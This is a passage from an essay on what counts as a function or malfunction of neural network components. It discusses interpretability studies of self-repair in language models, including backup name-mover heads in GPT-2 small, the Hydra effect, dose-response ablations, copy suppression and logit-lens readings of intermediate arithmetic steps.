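People can also use one model for conflicting purposes at the same time. A developer may design a chatbot to refuse to write fraudulent emails, while a fraudster tries to use it to write them. Since Williams's definition covers design, deployment and use, a component that produces refusals may serve one function and obstruct another. Giving priority to the developer would settle this case, but then the polling company could not give the model a new function. The alternative is to hold that a component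 malfunctions only relative to a purpose. This brings the account closer to Cummins's, in which a function is relative to a capacity that someone wants to explain, but here the capacity is one that someone wants the system to have. The research questions of the Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, include the role of users' and designers' intentions in shaping component functions.

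Spare parts raise a different problem. By Williams's definition, a component has a function if it contributes to what the system is for, and an idle spare contributes nothing while the main part works. This hardly matters for a car's spare tyre, because somebody put it there for a purpose. If it is flat, it is defective even if nobody ever needs it. Avizienis and colleagues would call this a dormant fault, meaning one that hasn't caused an error. But nobody put a spare attention head into a language model, so we can't call an idle head defective on the same grounds.

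One solution is to count reliability as part of the model's purpose. People want a model to answer correctly on many kinds of input, including those on which one of its components goes wrong. A detector that affects the answer only on words like "lens" therefore contributes to the reliability that users want. This is harder to say of a head that becomes active only after someone removes another head. A spare tyre is useful because tyres get punctures on ordinary roads, but a deployed model rarely loses a head unless a researcher ablates one. If the heads that take over after such an ablation do nothing at other times, and nobody needs the model to withstand the loss, they have no deployment function, so failing to take over would not be a malfunction.

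## What experiments that remove components show about compensation

GPT-2 small contains heads that take over when a researcher removes others. Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while checking their account of the task with Mary and John. They ablated all three name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and the margin between the two names fell by only 5%.

Whatever sets the standard for a component working correctly, we need to know how often networks compensate for components that fail to meet it, because the more a network compensates, the less we can learn about its parts from its correct answers. But ablating a head only removes its contribution, and a network that can compensate for a missing signal may not be able to compensate for a wrong one.

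### Heads that take over from the name-movers

Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affected the output directly once the name-movers were removed, and called the eight strongest "backup name-movers". In the intact model, four of these closely resembled name-movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and one favoured the first "John". The last seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, so here it copied the second "John". Rushing and Nanda add that on more varied text, backups sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. Backups can therefore have a deployment function because of what they do on other text.

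Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units so that the network learns to work without them. If so, the function of the backups under the selection view would be to stand in for other heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, though it may still play a part in GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the token the model favoured. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and remeasured the direct effects of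 all later layers.

For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect of the missing layer. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, and by more if later layers relied on the missing layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

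Some of the recovery came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the favoured token. When the layer that raised the score was removed, these MLPs lowered it less. A component like this is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes another component's contribution and does so less when the other weakens. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

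McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a toy network whose output is y = x + f, where x is a component that normally equals the input u. In the erasure version, f = −x, so y is always 0. In the self-repair version, f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 doesn't change the output in either version. If x is instead 5 when u is 3, the output is still 0 in the erasure version, but it is 8 instead of 3 in the self-repair version.

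| State of x, with u = 3 | Output with erasure | Output with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0 | 3 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 3 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0 | 8 |

The erasing part cancels a wrong value as completely as a right one. The backup compensates for a missing value, but it makes a wrong value worse by adding the right value to it. Two networks can therefore compensate equally well for an ablation but respond quite differently to an error.

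A model in ordinary use never loses a layer, so it is unclear why it should have backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would make backups useful then.

### Comparing a head's direct effect with the change in the logit

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They define

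self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Suppose a head raises the correct logit by 0.5, and ablating it reduces this effect to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers ablated each head of the model Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, then repeated the measurements on other models. For each head, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. When they ablated heads in later layers, other components often compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair, but usually only in part. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved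 the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit.

The top 2% of tokens are those on which a head raises the correct logit most, so they are poor candidates for finding errors. Suppose a head lowers the correct logit by 0.5. If nothing else changed, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.1, self-repair is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The rest of the network contributes 0.4 less without the head, so it had been offsetting most of the head's effect. A compensated error would produce a negative number like this, but a head can also lower the correct logit without being in error, as counterweights do.

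Part of the recovery doesn't come from any component. The final rescaling of the residual stream, known as layer normalisation, divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the new number S′ is smaller, and every remaining contribution counts for more. When only the rescaling comes after the ablated head,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

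Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling recovers 0.19 of the 0.5 even though no other component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as rough because such fractions are hard to measure.

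The researchers first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but the rescaling made them more cautious. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for, so some apparent repairs may be accidents.

A few neurons also help offset the loss of a head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most in the last MLP, out of 11,008, made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensated most changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so it would be hard to argue that any of them has the specific function of repairing that head.

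### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues returned to the name-movers with a method for finding backups, which they call conditional co-ablation. Removing the three name-movers reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. The table shows how much GPT-2 small's heads contributed directly to the margin before and after the removal.

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after |
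|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

With the name-movers removed, the known backups contribute 1.11 more and the other heads contribute 1.16 more, so about half of the compensation comes from heads that had not been listed as backups. Some of it probably comes from the two heads that lower a name's score, which have less to counteract without the name-movers.

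Gong and colleagues also compared the effect of removing heads together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

| Heads removed | Separate reductions in the margin, added up | Reduction when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so removing them one at a time would miss about half of the group's effect. Half of the margin still remains after all eleven are removed.

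Conditional co-ablation uses this difference to search for backups. For each candidate head, a researcher ablates it in the intact network and measures how much the logits change. The researcher then removes the name-movers, ablates the candidate again and measures the further change. The score is

score = E(change without the name-movers) − E(change with the name-movers).

E measures the size of a change. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives that token, then

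E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over the test sentences. This is a variance, and it is zero when every logit changes by the same amount, since such a change leaves the probabilities as they were. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. The known backups scored about 0.08 on average, and the other heads about zero.

A proof explains why the second measurement is necessary. Imagine a network whose output is

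base + [q + (1 − q)a]w.

Here w is the push towards the right answer, and q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if someone has removed it. The backup's activation, a, is 1 unless someone ablates it. An irrelevant component also has an activation of 1, which the rest of the network doesn't use.

| Components ablated | Value in square brackets |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Backup | 1 |
| Irrelevant component | 1 |
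| Primary | 1 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 1 |

While the primary is present, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activation, and ablating either doesn't change the output. Small changes to either also have no effect on the output, because 1 − q is zero. Any score based only on these three measurements of the intact network must therefore be the same for both components. On the role view, they differ only if the capacity being explained includes continuing to work after the primary is lost.

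The proof still allows an intact network to contain traces of its backups. Its wiring may reveal the backups, as it would in this example, and real backups are rarely completely idle. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by how much they attend to the right name, without ablating anything, separates the known backups from other heads very well, but a researcher has to know what name-movers do before trying this.

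Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation by ranking the 141 heads other than the name-movers and calculating the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation gave 0.941, while the best standard method for the intact network gave 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name-movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect with and without the name-movers.

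Ablations about as disruptive as removing the name-movers did not reveal the same heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name-movers in depth and in how much their removal reduced the margin and changed the overall output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave a figure of about 0.40, worse than guessing. The result doesn't come from the final rescaling either. When they held the network's rescaling factors at their original values, the figure for the name-movers rose to 0.983.

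Researchers had originally identified the backups by removing the name-movers, which may also have favoured a score that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five likely backups using only measurements of the intact network. Their score also found these, reaching 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

Only four of the eight known backups were among the score's top eight. The other four heads in the top eight may also be backups, because the top eight do some of the compensating. After removing the name-movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups and 0.27 when they held eight random heads.

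The evidence is weaker beyond this example. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A researcher must also choose which components to remove first, so the method can find backups only for parts the researcher already considers important.

### Weakened and damaged heads

A component that still works, but poorly, can trigger some of the same compensation as removing it entirely. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

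In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) damaged heads by quantisation, which means storing weights less precisely to save memory. In a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, they took ten heads that do much the same work as name-movers and stored their weights in a deliberately crude 4-bit form. On the task with Mary and John, the heads' direct contribution to the margin fell by 1.70, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54.

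These heads malfunction in the same sense as a head with weights altered by a storage fault, and the network in the experiment made up for most of the loss. The experiment is stronger evidence about malfunction than an ablation, though researchers caused the damage on purpose.

Compensation may be less effective in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models by ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 from the margin directly. They divide the outcome as

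H = D − R − B − N,

where H is the fall in the margin and D is the contribution lost. R is what the network regains because certain counterweights subtract less, B is the net change in all the other components, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. In the smallest model, R, B and N together came to about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the margin fell by about 0.38, which means that the network offset only a quarter of the loss. Quantisation by a less crude method gave a similar pattern, with 55% of the loss reaching the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest.

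The main reason seems to be that the smaller model's counterweights normally subtract more from the margin (about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model), so the margin can recover more when they weaken. The largest model still has useful backups, since its margin fell by a further 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from responding to an ablation. But the net response of all the remaining heads except the counterweights was only 0.07, perhaps because some heads' responses cancel others. The study covers one kind of sentence, and McGrath and colleagues found about 70% compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model of another family on a different task, so size can't be the only factor.

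None of these experiments tests what happens when an undamaged name-mover copies the wrong name, "John", at full strength. The counterweights that Gupta and colleagues studied lower the score of whichever name the network is about to predict, so they should offset part of the error. The backups might not help. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head that completes a task may also write a signal that the task no longer needs doing. If so, a name-mover that copied the wrong name might write the same signal, and the backups would not change their output.

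### Lesions and gene knockouts

Biologists faced this problem long before anyone ablated an attention head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* describes the reasoning behind many experiments as John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If a phenomenon occurs in one situation and not in another, and the situations differ in only one other factor, that factor is causally relevant. Geneticists reason this way when they disable, or knock out, a gene in some mice and compare them with ordinary mice. Neurologists do the same when they infer what a brain region does from what a patient can't do after an injury to it.

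The method works well when the comparison reveals a difference. But mice often look normal after a knockout, and patients may regain an ability as other regions take over. This doesn't mean that the gene or region had been doing nothing.

*Robustness and Modularity*, by Boone, discusses a more far-reaching conclusion from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who argued in 2008 and 2009 that many complex systems are not modular and that biologists need new methods for studying them. A system is modular if someone can change one causal relationship in it without changing the others. A mousetrap is modular. If you pull the hammer back by hand, the catch no longer determines where the hammer starts, but the spring drives the hammer as before. If disabling a gene makes the rest of the organism reorganise itself, the experimenter has changed many relationships at once and can't tell what the gene was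 doing.

Boone replies that an outcome can stay the same without the system reorganising itself. A car might have a second carburettor that starts when the first fails, which is mere redundancy. Many biological systems also use feedback to reach a particular result, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm when someone opens a window. The thermostat follows the same rule throughout, so feedback is compatible with modularity. Woodward, in *Mechanistic Explanation*, also gives modularity an important role in explaining mechanisms, though he agrees with John Dupré that many biological systems need less machine-like explanations.

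When removing a part changes nothing, a more practical response is to use Craver's other tests of a part's role, such as substituting one part for another. Conditional co-ablation follows similar reasoning by removing a part in two different settings.

I think Mitchell's argument is weaker for transformers than for organisms. A mouse missing a gene develops without it, and a patient's brain can relearn over months, but an ablation leaves a network's remaining weights unchanged. Each later component applies its usual rule to a different input. There is no feedback within a single prediction, because the layers run in one direction. The rules that produce the compensation must therefore be in the weights before anyone removes a head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation itself is already there too.

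## Whether the compensation is already present before the damage

One interpretation of self-repair is that damage recruits a part that was idle, which is why Gong and colleagues call the backup name-movers dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue instead that the part was already working against the damaged one. In their view, this opposition falls away when the damaged part is removed, and the answer partly recovers.

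A compensating part that is fully dormant before the damage has no selected function unless the main component sometimes fails during training. A part that is already active can have a selected function, but that function may be unrelated to repair.

A single ablation can't distinguish between the readings because it shows a part's behaviour at only two settings, with the main component present and with it removed. The table shows how much two hypothetical parts contribute to the right answer's margin. One switches on when the main component's signal becomes weak. The other contributes 1 on its own and less as the main signal gets stronger.

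| Strength of the main signal | Part that switches on | Part that responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

The contributions of both parts go from 0 to 1 when a researcher removes the main component, so a contribution of zero in the intact network doesn't prove that a part is idle. To tell the two parts apart, a researcher has to weaken the main signal gradually.

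### Turning an ablation into a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this with four instruction-tuned language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They took true statements from a public collection of facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. The models had to answer "True" or "False" to each statement. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. The margin here is the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the same average for the wrong verdict.

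In each model, one or two neurons carry much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. The researchers call them the core. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, then at dose λ they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 − λ(a′ − a)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it midway between its values on the true and false statements, so the neuron no longer distinguishes them. A dose of −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the other statement. For example, if the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of 1, ½, 0 and −1 on the true statement set it to 6, 5, 4 and 2.

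Every ordinary ablation also applies a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting this neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes well past the value for a false statement. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. Using the neuron's average activation gives a dose near 0 for most pairs, but for some pairs in these models it reached 5.1 in magnitude. If the replacement comes from a random statement in a balanced set, the dose is close to 1 about half the time, so the ablation hardly changes anything. Uncontrolled doses may be one reason Rushing and Nanda, who took replacements from random text, found that self-repair varied so much from token to token.

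With the core at a given dose, the researchers measured the contributions of directions in later parts of the network. Using the weights alone, they chose directions that make words such as "wrong" or "genuine" more or less likely. Most of these directions are single neurons. For each one, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A contribution is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

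### The affine law

The researchers found that the contribution E changes almost in a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the core's signal affects the direction's contribution, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral. The fits allow "own" to differ slightly between true and false statements. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

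A neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model has an "own" of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. Under the law, its contribution should be −0.79 in the unaltered model and about 0 at a dose of −1. The measured averages were −0.76 and +0.04. The researchers left doses of ½ and −½ out of the fit. For these, the law predicts −0.59 and −0.19, and the measurements differed from the predictions by at most about 2% of the neuron's full range.

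Of the 81 directions that the core can affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, since the researchers looked only at directions that write words about truth and falsity. The count also gives little evidence about whether the lines are straight, because the researchers tested only the slope when deciding which directions to include.

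The evidence that the response is linear comes from two doses left out of the fits, where the lines predicted between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation, measured by R². These doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well, and a quadratic had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The curvature was small, though, and the responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The experiment therefore shows that the response is gradual, which rules out a single sudden switch at the same dose for every statement.

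The straight lines don't rule out switches at different doses, because they fit averages over hundreds of pairs. If a neuron jumped from −1 to 0 on every pair, but the dose at which it jumped varied evenly between 1 and −1, its average would also rise in a straight line. Only curves for individual statements could exclude this.

The final rescaling of the residual stream can't explain the results. It multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support, yet many directions made that change. In the three directions the researchers audited, it explained at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is compatible with this, because they removed a head's contribution, which tends to shorten the stream, whereas a dose replaces the contribution with another value.

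Directions whose input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same kinds of response also appeared in the models before instruction tuning. This makes it unlikely that the intervention created the connection. But a dormant backup would also need weights that connect it to the main component, so we can't conclude from the alignment alone that the connection is active in ordinary use.

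### The name-movers on the same scale

The task with Mary and John is a fairer test, because other researchers had already chosen the model, the task and the heads. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu used two of GPT-2 small's three name-movers as the core and paired each sentence with a copy with the names swapped. Seven of the ten heads they tested in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* labels five of these seven as backup name-movers, so the law covers heads that earlier work had described as dormant.

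Those five had fairly shallow slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to L10H7, one of the two heads that lower the right name's score. The other, L11H10, was among the three heads that didn't follow the law, because its response curved. L11H10 depended on L10H7, and its response became linear when the researchers applied the dose to L10H7 as well.

One of the seven counterweights is the third name-mover, which is among the heads that contribute most to the right name. A head with a negative slope can therefore still support the right answer. The slope means that the head contributes less to the answer when the other name-movers contribute more. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this, since the documented backups together already supported the right name in the intact network.

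Two kinds of head therefore share one name under the law. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already separated them by what they attend to. When the name-movers write "Mary", L10H7 and L11H10 attend to "Mary" more and lower its score. Backup heads attend to it less, so they raise its score less. Weakening the name-movers raises the contributions of both kinds to that score, and both slopes are negative. But before the weakening, L10H7 was lowering the correct name's score, while the backup heads were only raising it less than they otherwise would. "Backup" is still a reasonable description of the second kind, but the experiment challenges the idea that such heads are idle until the network is damaged.

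The main experiment covers only one task, with one-word answers, and the GPT-2 test covers only ten heads. The evidence is also somewhat sensitive to the method. When the researchers left the unaltered dose out of the fit, two of the ten heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head in an earlier layer, which the name-movers can't affect, appeared to have a reliable one.

### A head that lowers repeated words

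Wang and colleagues called L10H7 and L11H10 negative name-movers. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 across ordinary web text and found that it does something more general than lowering the scores of names, which they call copy suppression. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components in GPT-2 small predict "love" again, and L10H7 lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

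The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's output when it attends to a single token, and for 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression explains why the head opposes "Mary". The name-movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers that prediction. Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair, since the head has less to suppress once the name-movers are removed. The two negative name-movers account for 39% of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads.

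L10H7 improves GPT-2 small's predictions on average, but it makes the correct next token less likely almost as often as it makes it more likely. Most other heads in the last three layers directly harm predictions on more than a quarter of tokens. Two of them do so on most tokens, although their average effect is still useful.

A head can reduce a model's average loss even if it usually makes the prediction worse. Suppose that a model has only two candidate words and favours one by a margin of 3, and that a head always reduces this margin to 2. If the favoured word is right, the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.13. If it is wrong, the loss falls from 3.05 to 2.13. The head therefore reduces the average loss as long as the favoured word is wrong more than about 8% of the time, which means it could raise the loss in nine cases out of ten and still be useful.

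### Opposition as error and as regulation

A component's push against the right answer is weak evidence of malfunction if such opposition is normal in networks. Counting every such push as an error would mean that networks are full of compensated errors. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites a 2026 study of 18 models by Mark Oskin, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token typically outweighed those supporting it by about seven to one. It also cites studies of neurons that reduce a model's confidence and of heads that cancel what others write.

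There is a good case that L10H7 makes no error in the sentence about Mary and John. Its attention depends on which word the network already favours, and the network does favour "Mary". If the head's state represents anything, it correctly represents that fact. The head would be mistaken if it suppressed a word that the network didn't favour, or failed to suppress one that it did. The calculations from the weights suggest that it rarely suppresses words such as "of" and "the", but this may not be a failure either. McDougall and colleagues point out that seeing "the" once gives little reason to expect it again, so there may be no unwarranted copying to suppress.

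It is less certain which job training gave the head. McDougall and colleagues consider three possibilities: limiting overconfidence, correcting careless copying, and stopping the model from repeating the current token, which is a particular risk in models like GPT-2 small that use the same matrix to read and write tokens. They also warn that a head may have formed for one reason and now help in another way, so the selection view leaves open whether its function is the original job or the present one. But under any of the three, the head seems to be doing its job when it lowers "Mary", even though this hurts on a sentence where the model happens to be right.

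*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives some support to the idea that suppression corrects copying. In three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, writing the repeated name was already harmful when the models performed worst during training, and suppression developed later. In each finished model, the head that did most to suppress the repeated name attended to the name's second occurrence and lowered the name's score. In the example, this lowers "John", which helps the model choose "Mary". But the heads in that study aren't the ones in GPT-2 small that lower the right name, so their history doesn't settle how L10H7 arose.

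The strongest opposing neuron in the experiments on true and false statements is in the last layer of the Qwen model. In the unaltered model, it reduces the margin by 5.7 nats, the natural-logarithm units in which logits are measured. That is the total for a pair of statements, or about 2.9 nats per statement, and the model still judges both correctly. The table shows the effect of changing the dose. Both columns give totals per pair, averaged over all pairs.

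| Dose to the core | Margin of the right verdict | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unaltered) | 18.8 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 8.5 | −1.0 |
| −3 | −4.7 | +6.2 |
| −5 | −15.8 | +8.4 |
| −7 | −23.4 | +8.7 |

The neuron pushes less against the right verdict as that verdict's lead shrinks, and when the dose is strong enough to make the model answer wrongly, it pushes toward the right verdict. In every row, then, it pushes against whichever verdict is ahead, much as L10H7 pushes against whichever repeated word is ahead. A neuron that was simply wrong about the statements would keep pushing the same way whatever happened to the core. The last three doses take the core outside its normal range of activation, but the fall from 5.7 to 1.0 happens within that range.

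This pattern fits regulation better than misjudgement, but the neuron could still be wired backwards, because such a neuron would also oppose whatever the core supports. The opposition is useful regulation rather than a wiring fault if it helps somewhere. McDougall and colleagues showed that L10H7 reduces the loss on ordinary text. The experiment with doses didn't measure this for the Qwen neuron or the other counterweights. Testing whether they are regulators would require ablating each one on a wide range of text and checking whether the predictions get worse.

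The standard may also depend on what people use the model for. Someone who only wants correct verdicts doesn't benefit from the Qwen neuron on the tested pairs, where it makes right answers less certain. On the deployment view, the neuron has no function in that task, so it can't malfunction by failing to perform one, though it may still be a nuisance. If the user also wants the model to be suitably unsure about harder statements, the neuron could have a function, which it might perform by reducing the margin.

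### How to find a part that switches on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* says that its account of self-repair would be refuted if a compensating part had almost no connection to the main component's signal in the undamaged network but became active after an ablation. The paper calls this genuine gating and acknowledges that it has not been ruled out.

To look for gating, a researcher could weaken all three name-movers together in small steps, starting close to their normal output, and record each later head's contribution at every step. Opposition that was already present, or support that a head was suppressing, would begin to change at the first step. The contribution of a head that switches on would stay flat at first and then rise. Each sentence would need its own curve, because averaging over switches at different points could produce a straight line. Conditional co-ablation would also be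 a better way to choose the heads than a search for neurons that write "true" or "false", which could miss the dormant ones.

Some existing results favour a gradual response. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in quarter steps, the backups' outputs grew by nearly equal amounts. McDougall and colleagues added the output of one name-mover, at various strengths, to the signal that guides the negative name-movers' attention. The stronger the added output, the more they attended to the right name. The backups, however, didn't respond consistently to the part of the name-movers' output that directly raises the name's score, so something else in that output must help to control them.

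The best candidates for a switch are L10H1 and L10H6, the two labelled backups that didn't follow the law. Their contributions stayed flat at every dose, including the most extreme. But the dose reached only two of the three name-movers, and researchers had identified the backups by removing all three. The recruitment reading predicts heads that stay flat under partial damage and become active only after complete removal. The evidence that these two heads behave this way is thin, because both showed a reliable slope with a different choice of replacement values.

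## Wrong or missing intermediate steps in undamaged networks that answer correctly

Ablations and doses show how a network responds when a researcher interferes with one of its parts. To learn whether parts also go wrong without interference, a researcher can decode an intermediate state of an undamaged network on inputs it answers correctly, then compare what the state seems to represent with the truth. Mismatches are common but hard to interpret.

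A probe can read a wrong intermediate value in a network that answers correctly for three reasons. The component may hold a wrong value that something else offsets (a compensated error). The network may have reached its answer by another route, without using that value. Or the component may hold the right value and the probe may have misread it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gives a similar warning about language models that choose actions. It asks a model factual questions about the same situation in which the model has to act. If the model gets a fact wrong but chooses the right action, this doesn't prove that it used a shortcut or that the wrong fact mattered.

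### A transplant that would tell the explanations apart

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave language models puzzles such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" Here da is 81 and the answer is 164. Suppose that a network answers 164, but a probe reads da as 80. A researcher could copy the state that should hold da into a run on the same puzzle with ab = 40, where da is 59 and the answer is normally 98.

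| What is true of the copied state | Answer to the second puzzle after the transplant |
|---|---|
| It holds 80, and something else made up for this in the first puzzle | 161 |
| It holds 81, and the probe misread it | 164 |
| The network doesn't use it | 98 |

The test works only if the transplant leaves behind whatever offset the error, as when moving one of two inverted comparisons exposed its mistake. Real transplants also have less clear effects. When Brauer and colleagues copied states between puzzles of this kind, the first puzzle's answer rose from about 236th place to 15th among the possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. A researcher would therefore have to compare the scores of 161 and 164 rather than wait for the model to output either one.

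### Correct sums with unreadable addends

Brauer and colleagues studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which made the models more accurate. They then used the logit lens to read the hidden states at the filler. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). When the answer was right, both addends were among the two highest-ranked numbers in 74% of cases for Kimi K2 but only 35% for DeepSeek V3. Taken at face value, this means DeepSeek V3 got most of its correct sums without one or both of the numbers it had to add.

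The readout explains much of this. When at least one addend was missing from the top two, the first addend was still among the decoded numbers 92.5% of the time and the second 77% of the time. When the second was there, its median rank was third. The sum is also a number and often took one of the top two places, which lowers the score when a network completes the calculation. With one kind of filler, both of DeepSeek V3's addends were in the top two for 55% of its wrong answers but only 34% of its right ones, because the sum hardly appeared when the model failed to compute it.

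The puzzles with equations show the same thing more clearly. Across 1,824 correct answers from DeepSeek V3, the highest-ranked number was the intermediate value (da in the example) 55% of the time. In the remaining cases, it was usually the correct value of another quantity, either the next product, 3da (67%), or the final answer (14%). It was unrelated to the puzzle in only 5% of the remaining cases, which is about 40 answers, or 2% of the total. These would be the natural ones to test with a transplant, but even they may be noise, since the intermediate value was among the ten highest-ranked numbers in 97% of all correct answers.

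Brauer and colleagues checked the readout in two ways. When they scored each example against the list of tokens decoded from another example, accuracy fell to about 1%, so the lists reflect the particular question. They also used a different lens, which accounts for how later layers respond to a state. With it they found the addends and their sum at the same places, with accuracies within two points of the logit lens, so the results are less likely to come from a fault in one lens. But both lenses express a state as tokens, so both could miss a number that the network stores in some other form.

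A more permissive readout can instead report steps that it worked out itself. Brauer and colleagues gave the 50 highest-ranked tokens to another language model and asked it what the first model had been thinking about. It named both addends in 82% of cases for DeepSeek V3. When they replaced the two addends in the list with random numbers, it still named both original addends in 39% of cases, presumably by working them out from the names of elements in the list. A trained probe may likewise calculate a result from the operands rather than find it in the network. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) considers this possibility. Its probes succeeded only in deeper layers, whereas a probe that did all the arithmetic itself should succeed wherever the operands are readable. The paper concludes that the probes probably refine partial information about the result. If so, some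 of the errors in a probe's output may come from the probe rather than the network.

### Answers that don't need the missing step

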